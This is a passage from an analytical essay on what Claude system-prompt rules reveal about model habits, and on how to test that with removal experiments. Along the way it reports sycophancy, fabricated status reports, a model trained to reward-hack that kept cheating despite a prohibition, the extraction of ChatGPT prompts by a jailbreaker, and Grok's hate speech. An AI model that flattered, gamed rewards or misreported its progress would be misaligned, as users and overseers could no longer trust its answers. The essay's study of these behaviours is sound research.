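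A comparison can only cover the prompts that Anthropic publishes. For current models, Anthropic releases one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish, so a rule that disappears from the archive may still apply in those chats.

The archive may also omit a revision. Anthropic added a rule about rude users to the Haiku 4.5 prompt on 19 November 2025. The two dated prompts on that model's page are from October 2025 and January 2026, so a reader relying on the page would date the rule two months too late.

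### What an added, kept or reworded rule can mean

The date of a new rule doesn't show when the habit behind it began. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and on 30 October added a rule to its system prompt against "mannered devices", including asides between em-dashes, colons that set up a reveal, and the stock phrases "worth noting" and "honest caveat" (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The model's name in the API stayed the same, so its weights presumably hadn't changed. If Opus 5 wrote this way in October, it probably did so in July too, and Anthropic either hadn't noticed or hadn't minded enough to write a rule.

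The item "honest caveat" is curious because the July prompt already banned "honestly". Opus 5 may have replaced the banned word with a related phrase, the kind of substitution Askell tried to prevent by listing words like "certainly". Or it may have used both from the start.

A rule that stays in the prompt for a long time may correct a persistent habit. The Claude 4 prompt of May 2025 limited Claude to one question per reply, and the limit was still in the Opus 5 prompt 18 months later. Perhaps several rounds of training had failed to stop Claude from asking too many questions. But a short rule is easy to keep, and Anthropic may prefer one question at a time or may not have tested whether Claude still needs the limit. Anthropic deleted the limit from the Fable 5.1 prompt but kept the rest of the sentence, so the change was probably deliberate.

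Rewording a rule often only saves space. In April 2026, the Opus 4.7 prompt used 27 words to forbid bullet points in refusals and give the reason. By the end of October, it used 16 words with the same meaning, according to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). Edits like this provide little evidence about the model. A new example or a different list of banned words is more likely to reflect something the developer has learned.

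### Whether a deleted rule means a repaired model

The idea of a hotfix cycle implies that a developer deletes a rule once a newer model no longer needs it. Breunig's evidence was that the Claude 4 prompt no longer contained the Claude 3.7 rules on counting letters and classic puzzles.

The cycle can explain these deletions only if Claude 3.7 had the faults and training removed them from Claude 4. Willison's informal trials tested only the second condition. Sonnet 4 passed the letter-counting test, but the question about "strawberry" was already famous, so the model could have learned the answer without becoming better at counting. Asking about a few dozen less familiar words would be a better test.

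The model still failed the altered surgeon riddle with the old puzzle rule restored, so only one of the two deletions fits the hotfix cycle. A few answers from one model are enough to reject the idea that a deletion always follows a repair, but not to show how often it does.

Retraining almost certainly doesn't explain one deletion from a later prompt, because the model stayed the same. In April 2026 the Opus 4.7 prompt had a section telling Claude to make a reasonable attempt at a vague request instead of interviewing the person first. By 30 October the section was gone, although the model still had the same name in the API. Anthropic had probably condensed the text, since it kept a shorter instruction to try to address an ambiguous question before asking for clarification.

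Anthropic's prompts for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 told Claude not to ask safety assessment questions when it suspects that someone is in a mental health crisis. The first Opus 5 prompt, in July, had no such rule. A reader comparing the prompts that month might have concluded that Opus 5 had learned in training not to ask these questions. On 30 October Anthropic restored the rule in almost the same words. The company may have discovered that the model still needed it, or someone may have left it out by mistake.

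Training does sometimes make an instruction unnecessary. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president, and the 4.7 prompt left this out. Willison links the omission to the newer model's knowledge, which extended to January 2026. The case is convincing because Anthropic published that date, but the instruction supplied missing information rather than correcting a quirk.

If a developer deletes a rule from the system prompt of a newer model, a reader should think it more likely that training fixed the fault, but only modestly. Suppose the developer deletes a rule 60 percent of the time when training has fixed the fault and 30 percent of the time when it hasn't (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 2, so a reader who thought a fix was 50 percent likely before seeing the deletion should now think it 67 percent likely.

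### The ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward"

The rule against these three words shows how much a conclusion can depend on which prompts a reader compares. Anthropic included the rule in the Opus 4.6 prompt, dropped it for Opus 4.7, and brought back a version of it for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a prompt from less than two weeks later, doesn't contain it. The table lists the prompts by date.

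| Prompt | Date in 2026 | Words it bans | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | None | |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | genuinely, honestly, actually | No |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | None | |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |
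| Opus 4.7, revised | 30 October and 9 November | None | |
| Opus 5, revised | 30 October and 9 November | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |

In April, Willison compared Opus 4.6 with 4.7 and wrote that the rule was gone "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way". In September, Breunig compared Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and interpreted the rule as a hotfix. Each interpretation is reasonable for the two prompts compared, but applying the same reasoning to every change in the table would imply that the habit disappeared twice and came back twice in seven months.

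Fable 5's prompt lacks the rule found in Opus 4.8's, but Fable 5 was not a successor to Opus 4.8. Anthropic places it in a separate tier above the Opus models, and its habits may differ. Within the Opus line, the rule is missing only from 4.7's prompt. In the Fable line, it first appears with 5.1.

Breunig suggested that the Fable 5.1 rule was added either because the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out or because someone reported it too late. Anthropic had banned the word for Opus 4.6 seven months earlier, so the problem was probably not new to the company, though someone may still have noticed too late that Fable had the same habit. The rule's return in model after model fits the first explanation better.

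Several explanations fit the whole series:

- The models differ. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 used the words less than the others, so Anthropic left the rule out of their prompts.
- All the models overuse the words. Anthropic left the rule out when it thought training had solved the problem, then restored it when complaints continued.
- Anthropic dislikes the words and has applied a house style inconsistently, whatever each model's habits are.
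- The rule was in an unpublished version of the prompt for Opus 4.7 or Fable 5.

The October revision of the Opus 4.7 prompt somewhat supports the first explanation. Its section on tone and formatting is now nearly identical to the one for Opus 4.8, but without the word ban. If Opus 4.7 had the same habit, the revision would have been an easy time to restore the rule.

However, Opus 4.7's revised prompt also lacks a child-safety rule that the prompts for Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all contain. The rule forbids Claude to explain the coded terms people use to trade images of child abuse. Opus 4.7 is unlikely to be the only one of these models that doesn't need it. Anthropic may just update the older model's prompt less thoroughly, in which case the missing word ban is weak evidence about the model.

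For Opus 4.8, Anthropic banned "actually" instead of "straightforward", but the Opus 5 prompt returns to the original list of "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It seems more likely that the writer copied the older rule than that someone counted the words Opus 5 overused and got the same list, which would be a slight coincidence. The reason that Anthropic added also fits "genuinely" and "honestly" better than "straightforward", since people use the first two to insist that they mean what they say. The rule is therefore weaker evidence that Opus 5 overused "straightforward" than that it overused the other two words.

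Willison describes the words as "a common complaint about Claude's style", so house style alone probably doesn't explain the rule. Some Claude models probably overused the words in 2026. We can't tell from the prompts whether Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 were among them, but we could find out by counting the words in their answers through the API.

Breunig suggested watching whether the rule lasts into the next generation of models. Anthropic was still using it in November, nine months after the Opus 4.6 prompt, which is longer than a stopgap is usually expected to last. The November revision names newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and their prompts are the next ones to check for the rule.

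### When Anthropic dropped the flattery rule

Anthropic still included the Claude 4 rule against opening with praise in the Opus 4.1 prompt in August 2025, but not in the first Haiku 4.5 prompt, from 15 October.

The rule is also missing from every 2026 prompt in the table from Opus 4.7 onward. This is better evidence of a repair than the gaps in the "genuinely" rule, because Anthropic brought that rule back but apparently hasn't needed to restore this one. However, Anthropic dropped the longer instruction about evaluating people's theories critically at the same point, so it may have removed both in a general rewrite.

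Vennemeyer and colleagues measured excessive praise in Sonnet 4.6, which was released after Anthropic dropped the rule, so any repair was probably incomplete. Sonnet 4.6 may have stopped opening with "great question" but still praised people too much. Nobody has measured Claude 4 in the same way, so it isn't clear whether Claude improved.

### The rules against encouraging people to keep talking

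In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself, never to thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. Fable 5.1's prompt contains none of these instructions. In the hotfix cycle, developers remove a rule once training has fixed the behavior it targets, which suggests that the newer model had stopped doing these things.

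Breunig suggested two explanations for deleting the rules that require no change in the model. He thought the rules had, at best, caused conversations to end abruptly when they shouldn't and, at worst, led people to use Claude less. Anthropic has not published the data behind the deletion, which Breunig said he would love to see.

No version of the Opus 4.7 prompt has these rules. They appear in the prompts for Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June, but are missing from the prompts for Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 more than a month later. Because the rules are missing for two new models in different tiers, it is at least as plausible that Anthropic made a product decision as that it fixed the quirks separately in each model.

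Anthropic is unlikely to have made the cut just to shorten the prompt, because it kept nearly all the other text on wellbeing in the Fable 5.1 prompt and added a new rule about self-harm. It also dropped the limit of one question per reply, which would make sense if it wanted Claude to be more engaging. But it kept the instruction to let people end a conversation and not try to get another message from them, so it had not entirely dropped its concern about clinginess.

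The deleted rules may also have moved to a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish, as the rules for ending abusive conversations apparently did. Or training may have fixed the model's habit of inviting people to keep talking. To test this, someone could compare how often Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 do so without a system prompt. If they do so equally often, Anthropic removed the rules without removing the habit.

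### Why rules shared by several models are weak evidence about each

Willison compared the system prompts that Anthropic released with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and found that they differed only in the information about the model and one full stop. Both included the rule against flattery, but that doesn't mean both models flattered people. If only Sonnet 4 had done it, Anthropic might still have given both models the rule, since one text is easier to maintain than two.

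The earlier invented numbers for a narrow style rule show how much this matters. Suppose each model has a 30 percent chance of having a quirk, and one model's having it doesn't affect the other's chance. The developer writes a shared rule with a probability of 0.40 if at least one model has the quirk and 0.05 if neither does. The probability of the rule is then:

- 0.40 if Opus has the quirk;
- 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.155 if Opus doesn't have it, because Sonnet still might.

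The likelihood ratio for Opus is 0.40 / 0.155, or about 2.6, so the shared rule raises the probability that Opus has the quirk from 30 percent to about 53 percent. A rule written for Opus alone would raise it to 77 percent. The shared rule is much better evidence that at least one of the two models has the quirk, and raises that probability from 51 to 89 percent.

Sibling models are likely to share some training, so they probably have the same quirks more often than this example assumes. If two models always had the same quirks, a shared rule would be as informative about each model as a separate rule. The right figure for Opus 4 is probably between the example's figure for a shared rule and the figure for a separate rule.

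Prompts may also share a rule because it reflects company policy. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 prompt that Claude doesn't need to apologize to someone who is unnecessarily rude and can "insist on kindness and dignity". On 19 November 2025, it added the same text to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already in use. All three models may have been apologizing too much. But Anthropic also wrote that Claude deserves respectful engagement, and this view of how people should treat Claude would apply equally to every model. A company policy would explain the nearly simultaneous additions at least as well as three similar faults would.

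Shared text seems to have become more common since then. According to *evolution of claude system prompts*, the Sonnet 4.6 prompt adopted Opus-like text on mistakes and criticism in early 2026, and Anthropic renamed the prompt's sections to match those for Opus. A rule that comes from shared text is weaker evidence about any one model.

A rule that appears in only one model's prompt can be more informative, especially if the developer edited its other models' prompts on the same day. By contrast, on 30 October 2026 Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 identical new instructions on medicine for children. Claude was to check the product's label and never give a dose from memory. The two models belong to different generations, so the most likely reason is a general concern about children's safety.

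On the same day, only Opus 5 received the rule against mannered phrasing. This suggests that Anthropic had noticed the habit in Opus 5 in particular, or found it worse there. Or the company may no longer polish the style of an older model. Giving both models the same writing tasks through the API and counting the devices that the rule lists would help decide between these explanations.

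## Testing whether the quirk appears when the rule is removed

A removal test compares a model's outputs with and without one rule in the prompt, which can answer questions that comparing old and new prompts leaves open. In September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic cut a capitalized ban on code comments from Claude Code's prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* inferred from cuts like this one that training had made the instructions unnecessary. But by 9 December, according to a copy published as *Claude Code System Prompt*, the prompt for the same model again limited comments to places "where the logic isn't self-evident". Giving Sonnet 4.5 the same programming tasks with and without the ban would have shown whether the ban was still necessary.

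### Setting up the test

The tester first needs a definition of the behavior that two people would apply in the same way. For a rule against opening with praise, the definition might be that the first sentence of the reply speaks well of the user's question, idea or work. "Good question" would count, but "Great, here is the file" would not. Counting close variants of a forbidden phrase also helps. *Claude said I'm absolutely right!* (yoavf, 2025) tracked "absolutely right" in Claude Code sessions and counted plain "right" separately.

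Some behaviors can't be detected by searching for a phrase. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Anthropic describes an automatic classifier for sycophancy in conversations where people ask Claude for personal guidance. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

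Since rates differ this much by subject, the test questions should resemble what people send to the product, in roughly the same mix of subjects, and shouldn't mention the behavior. If the tester doesn't know the mix, it is better to report a rate for each subject than one average.

The tester then sends every question under three versions of the system prompt:

- the full prompt;
- the same prompt without the rule;
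- the same prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length where the rule was.

How to edit the prompt depends on the product. OpenAI's goblin command edits it for Codex. Claude Code users can change individual pieces of the prompt in their own installation with a tool called tweakcc, according to Piebald's *claude code system prompts*, a collection of the texts in Claude Code's compiled program. For a chat app, a tester can delete the rule from the published prompt and send the rest through the API. This only approximates the app, because the unpublished blocks are missing.

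A test that removes a rule has to keep everything else the same, including the tools and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Breunig and nilenso saw Opus 4.5 reason in code comments when they turned off its thinking mode, so the result of testing a rule about comments could depend on whether thinking mode is on.

Products also change while people are testing them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints about worse answers to three product changes, none of which affected the API. One was a bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Someone who tested Claude Code between 26 March and 10 April might easily have mistaken the repetition for a habit from training.

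The model itself can change during a test. *36 Days of Claude Code Logs* (2026) reports that one user's main model switched three times without notice, first from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6. A tester should therefore save the model name returned with each reply. Alternating among the three prompts is also safer than finishing one before starting the next, because any change during the test then affects all of them.

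Finally, someone shuffles the replies and removes their labels before scoring, so that the scorer doesn't know which prompt produced each reply. A program can count an exact phrase, but judgments, such as whether a sentence is praise, need a second scorer for at least a sample of the replies.

### What each comparison rules out

Suppose a tester sends 400 different questions under each prompt and counts the replies that open with praise. The numbers are invented.

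| System prompt | Replies that open with praise | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full, including the rule | 8 of 400 | 2% |
| Rule removed | 56 of 400 | 14% |
| Neutral sentence in its place | 54 of 400 | 13.5% |

Removing the rule raised the rate by 12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can calculate a 95 percent interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true difference:

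0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 400 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 400) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.037

The interval runs from about 8 to 16 points. Since it is nowhere near zero, chance is a poor explanation.

That calculation assumes 400 separate questions. If the tester had asked 40 questions ten times each, the replies to each question would resemble one another. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between such replies, the 400 replies would give about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 5 to 19 points.

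Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and joins the text on either side of it. The tester uses the neutral sentence to check whether these changes explain the difference in praise. Here the neutral prompt gives almost the same rate as the prompt without the rule, so the rule's content reduces praise. If the neutral prompt had produced praise in only 2 percent of replies, the tester would have to conclude that nearly any sentence in that position had the same effect. Blind scoring is needed because a scorer who expects more praise without the rule may find more.

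The result would be good evidence that this model opens with praise when nothing forbids it, and that the developer's rule prevents most of it. It would also show how often the model does this, which can't be learned from the rule's wording. It would not yet show that the praise comes from the weights, because another line in the prompt might be encouraging it.

### Rare quirks need many more replies

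A removal test works well for a habit that appears in one reply out of seven, but many quirks are much rarer. If a behavior occurs in a share p of replies, the probability of seeing none in n replies is (1 − p)^n. For 400 replies, that probability is below 5 percent only when p is greater than about 0.75 percent. A test of 400 replies that finds no cases therefore excludes rates above about 0.75 percent but not lower ones.

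If no replies show the quirk, dividing 3 by the number of replies gives roughly the lowest rate the test can exclude. Excluding a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 replies, and excluding 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

A developer sees far more replies than that. If a popular assistant writes ten million replies a day and one in a thousand contains an odd metaphor, employees and users have 10,000 chances a day to notice it. An outsider who collects 400 replies from the same model has a 67 percent chance of seeing none. So a developer may have had a good reason for a rule even if an outsider's test suggests it was unnecessary.

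The tester can choose prompts that are likely to bring the behavior out, such as requests for playful explanations of software when testing for the goblin habit. This makes the test better at detecting a quirk but worse at measuring how common it is in ordinary use.

### When removing the rule changes nothing

Now suppose that 8 of 400 replies open with praise when the rule is present, and 9 of 400 do when it is removed. The simplest explanation is that this model doesn't have the quirk, apart from those few replies, and that the developer wrote the rule as a precaution or carried it over from an earlier model. There are at least three other possible explanations.

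**The quirk appears only in certain conversations.** Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers who use the model through the API, describes one such quirk. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session or cuts its own work short, mostly when the surrounding software shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. A test made up of short questions would not reveal this quirk, no matter how many questions it included.

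Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own tests in April 2026. Opus 4.7 was much wordier than its predecessor, which Anthropic called "a notable behavioral quirk", so the company gave Claude Code a rule limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the rule had lowered performance by 3 percent, an effect the earlier tests had missed because they measured the wrong things. Anthropic withdrew the rule four days after release.

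The same caution applies to Anthropic's large cut to Claude Code's prompt. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" from the cut. But a model can flatter the user while solving a programming problem, so a coding score wouldn't show whether a habit had returned after the rule suppressing it was deleted.

**The developer has changed the model.** A new version may no longer do what the rule forbids. In that case, the test result is accurate for the current model but can't show why someone wrote the rule. If the older version is still available through the API, the tester can run the same questions on it.

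**Another rule discourages the same behavior.** The Claude Code prompt from December 2025 tells the model to avoid phrases such as "You're absolutely right". The same paragraph also asks for information "without any unnecessary superlatives, praise, or emotional validation", says that respectful correction is worth more than false agreement, and warns against instinctively confirming what the user believes. Deleting only the sentence about the phrase would leave three others that discourage the same thing.

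Testers can address this by removing overlapping rules both separately and together. In a hypothetical case with two overlapping rules, praise might stay at 3 percent when either rule is removed but rise to 14 percent when both are. A tester who only removed one rule at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

A rule that several models share may have been written for only one of them. Anthropic wrote its length limit because of Opus 4.7, but the limit also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since added guidance for its staff on restricting such changes to the model they are meant for, and it has promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model. If it keeps to this, newer rules in Claude Code will be better evidence about the model that receives them.

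### "You're absolutely right" in Claude Code

The rule against "You're absolutely right" is a good case for these methods because the evidence for the behavior doesn't depend on the rule. People had noticed the phrase well before December 2025. In September, yoavf wrote scripts that collected it from Claude Code sessions and a website that displayed the totals. The project's description mentions only counts of "absolutely right" and plain "right", which can't be turned into a rate without the number of messages in those sessions.

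Nick Heiner, vice president of product at the data company Surge AI, had used Opus 4.1 for more than 100 hours and Sonnet 4.5 for more than 20 hours in its first week. He wrote that with Sonnet 4.5, the phrase "absolutely right" appeared about 10 percent as often as before, and not just because Anthropic had "patched that language". He didn't make clear whether he meant a patch to the prompt or a change in training.

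The drop may well be real, since *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* notes that Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as less sycophantic. But Claude Code's prompt changed at the same time as the model, so Heiner's comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison also doesn't account for how often users corrected Claude, which is typically when it produces the phrase. Heiner found that Sonnet 4.5 made far fewer of the mistakes that had annoyed him in Opus 4.1. Fewer mistakes mean fewer corrections, so the phrase would become rarer even if Claude were just as likely to use it after each one. It would be more useful to measure how often the phrase appears per correction.

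According to nilenso, the excessive validation continued despite the rule. Behavior that persists despite a rule is separate evidence of a quirk, because it can be observed without removing the rule. It also shows that the rule isn't only a precaution. The rest of the prompt is unlikely to have caused the validation, because the whole paragraph containing the rule argues against flattery. However, users may have invited the phrase by the way they wrote, or quoting it in the prompt may have made it more likely.

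nilenso gives no figures, though, and "avoid" is weaker than "never". A model that cut its use of the phrase by nine tenths would be following the rule fairly well and could still irritate someone who spends all day with it.

The rule apparently disappeared when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Piebald's list from 17 April is consistent with this, since no title for a part of the main prompt mentions praise or objectivity, although a part with another title could still contain a single sentence on the subject. nilenso credits reinforcement learning with ending the habit, but it also reports that a larger section disappeared at the same time, so Anthropic may have been shortening the prompt rather than responding to an improvement in the model.

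A removal test could distinguish between these explanations. The tester would give Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 a series of coding tasks and correct each model partway through. Half of the corrections should be mistaken, because "You're absolutely right" is a reasonable reply to a valid correction. The tester would run each model with the old paragraph, without it, and with a neutral paragraph in its place. If training removed the habit, Opus 4.6 should rarely use the phrase under any of the three prompts, while Sonnet 4.5 should use it more often without the old paragraph.

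### How well models obey prohibitions

How to interpret persistent behavior depends on how reliably models obey their prompts in general. Measurements from 2026 vary widely. At one extreme, the small model that Zhao and colleagues trained to cheat on coding problems kept cheating under a system prompt that forbade it. The researchers had rewarded the cheating directly, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what one would expect of a commercial assistant with a verbal tic.

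A result for Claude Sonnet 4 is more encouraging. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), an article for Codex users, reports an experiment that Shah published in April 2026 under the name Silicon Mirror. Shah tested the model on 437 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. Explicit instructions against it, together with a second component that criticized each draft, reduced sycophantic responses from 9.6 to 1.4 percent, or from about 42 scenarios to 6. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the instructions, which would take a run with the instructions but without the critic.

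Anthropic reports that telling Fable 5 to check every statement about its progress against the result of a tool call "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks meant to produce them. For Fable 5.1, the company recommends a paragraph against unrequested code changes, which it says greatly reduces them with no measurable effect on task success. It gives no rates for either claim. Both instructions also explain at some length what the model should do instead, so a ban alone might work less well.

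These results can't be combined into one obedience rate, because the models, behaviors and instructions all differ, but they suggest that a well-written rule can hide most of a habit. In the invented example, someone who used only the app would see praise at the start of 2 percent of replies and might conclude that the model hardly ever flatters people, although the rate is seven times as high without the rule.

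### Prompting guides as a second check

Developers also describe their models' habits in their advice for API customers, who use the models without the chat app's rules. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to a separate guide for each current model, which explains how that model behaves differently and what to change in a prompt.

The guides support some interpretations of system prompt rules and undermine others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition of the Fable 5.1 guide, says that earlier models used too many bullet points and too much bold text in chats, and that many prompts contain rules written to reduce this. Anthropic doesn't name the models, but its statement directly supports Willison's guess that the Claude 4 rules on lists were a response to something Claude did.

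Fable 5.1 has the opposite tendency. It uses less bold text and is less likely to produce headers, lists and quotation marks, so Anthropic advises customers to delete their old formatting rules or replace them with advice on when to use formatting. A reader who saw a ban on lists in a company's prompt for Fable 5.1 would be wrong to conclude that the model overuses them.

The same thing happened with progress reports. Some earlier models gave so many updates during a task that people added instructions to hold all findings until the final response. Fable 5.1 gives fewer updates than Fable 5, and its developer says that its last message sometimes covers only the final step of the work. Its app prompt has a rule that a sign-off such as "Done." is not a reply, which suggests that some replies had contained nothing else. The similar fault the developer describes supports that reading.

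The guides also show that a prompt can lack a rule for a habit the developer knows about. Anthropic says that without guidance, Fable 5 may elaborate beyond what a task needs, listing options it won't pursue and explaining causes at length. Yet the app prompt for Fable 5 lacks the brevity rule found in the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. It would have been wrong to infer from the missing rule that Fable 5 was naturally brief, at least for the technical work the guide covers.

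According to the guide, Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to copy phrases from the source without marking them as quotations when it summarizes documents. This may be another reason, besides the lawsuits, for the long rule on lyrics and passages from books. The lawsuits are still the better explanation, because copying phrases into a summary is a different fault from reciting a song on request. But if the company had seen its new model copy more freely, it would have had an extra reason to tighten the rule when it did.

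The guide for Fable 5.1 recommends an instruction against "mannered prose", such as writing "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". Anthropic later added a rule against mannered devices to the app prompt for Opus 5. The tendency is therefore probably not unique to Opus 5.

Neither guide mentions overuse of "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward", the words that the app prompt for Fable 5.1 forbids, and the guide for that model says it uses fewer stock phrases. This makes it only slightly less likely that Fable 5.1 overuses the three words, because the guides focus on differences that affect customers' work. The guide for Fable 5 also recommends an instruction to pause only when the work "genuinely requires" the user. A test that counts "genuinely" in a model's answers should omit that instruction, since the model might copy the word from it.

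Anthropic's staff write both the guides and the app prompts, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. The guides also describe tendencies without giving rates, and mostly compare each model with the previous one. A model that uses "less bold text than before" could still use more than a person would.

System cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models, can fill some of these gaps when they give measured rates of flattery or mistaken refusals. To compare such a rate with a rule, the reader needs to know which system prompt the developer used, because the rule may already have lowered a rate measured with the app's prompt.

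## Telling trained quirks from behavior the prompt creates

When an assistant behaves strangely, its system prompt often contains a line that seems to explain why. Readers may wrongly blame that line for behavior that training caused, or overlook the prompt and mistake behavior it produced for a trained quirk. In 2025, people had to decide between these explanations in two public episodes, one involving ChatGPT and the other Grok.

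### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. VentureBeat (2025) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT said that a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote.

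OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the versions from before and after the sycophancy fix, according to Fortune (2025). Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one had "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" instead. Willison introduced the old text as the prompt that had caused the sycophancy. The next day, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but decided to believe it because OpenAI had not denied it.

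Willison later updated his comparison to report that OpenAI had said the line wasn't the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround while the company restored the old model. Other observers told him that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, it can't explain by itself why the flattery got so much worse in late April.

An improvement after the edit would not have shown that the old prompt was at fault, because an instruction against flattery can reduce it whether training or the prompt caused it. People did have good reasons to suspect the original line, since an OpenAI employee had blamed the system message and the wording seemed to invite flattery.

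OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not test for it before launch. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

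OpenAI's explanation is more credible than the guess about the "vibe" line, but it isn't proven. The company called it an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model without the new signal. The prompt may also have contributed, because a model that training had made more agreeable might take "match the user's vibe" further than its predecessor.

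To find out, OpenAI could run each version of the model with and without the line. The table shows one possible result, with invented rates of excessive praise.

| | Earlier model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| With the "vibe" line | 5% | 40% |
| Without it | 4% | 38% |

Here the update accounts for nearly all of the flattery. If the updated model had flattered people in only 10 percent of replies without the old instruction, the flattery would have depended on both that instruction and the new weights. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison.

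Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, said system prompts were too blunt a tool to steer nuanced behavior reliably, according to VentureBeat. Still, OpenAI planned to work on both its training techniques and its system prompts, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. So a rule against flattery in a later ChatGPT prompt would not show that the training fix had failed.

### Grok's outbursts in May and July 2025

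xAI traced Grok's troubles to the prompt. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X, whatever the question. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes someone who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about killings of white farmers. When users objected, Grok apologized and returned to the subject. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* dates to about 3:15 that morning. The company restored the earlier prompt, and by 21 May Grok was answering questions on the topic from mainstream academic sources.

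The sudden start is weaker evidence for a prompt change than it seems, because GPT-4o's flattery also worsened suddenly when OpenAI released new weights. Grok's return to one subject in answers about dogs and baseball is stronger evidence, because an instruction that accompanies every message can easily have that effect. According to State of Digital Publishing, independent researchers produced similar replies by putting before their questions a short text that told the model to treat the genocide claims as true. Their experiment shows that an instruction is enough to cause the behavior, but it doesn't show what the altered prompt contained.

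The prompt probably doesn't explain everything about Grok's politics that spring. Earlier in the year, xAI had added and then removed instructions that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers stayed softer after the removal. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its old criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control. A behavior that continues after the instruction that supposedly caused it is removed may have another cause.

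On 8 July 2025, Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Readers of its published prompt had an obvious reason to suspect the prompt, since xAI had recently added an instruction not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) quoted another new line, "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction on political incorrectness the same day.

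xAI's investigation pointed to different text. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company explained that a code change late on 7 July had added outdated instructions to what Grok received. They were active for 16 hours. By running "multiple ablations and experiments", which presumably included removal tests, xAI identified three lines as responsible:

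- an assurance that Grok tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the answer;
- an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the answer engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce views already in a thread, including hate speech.

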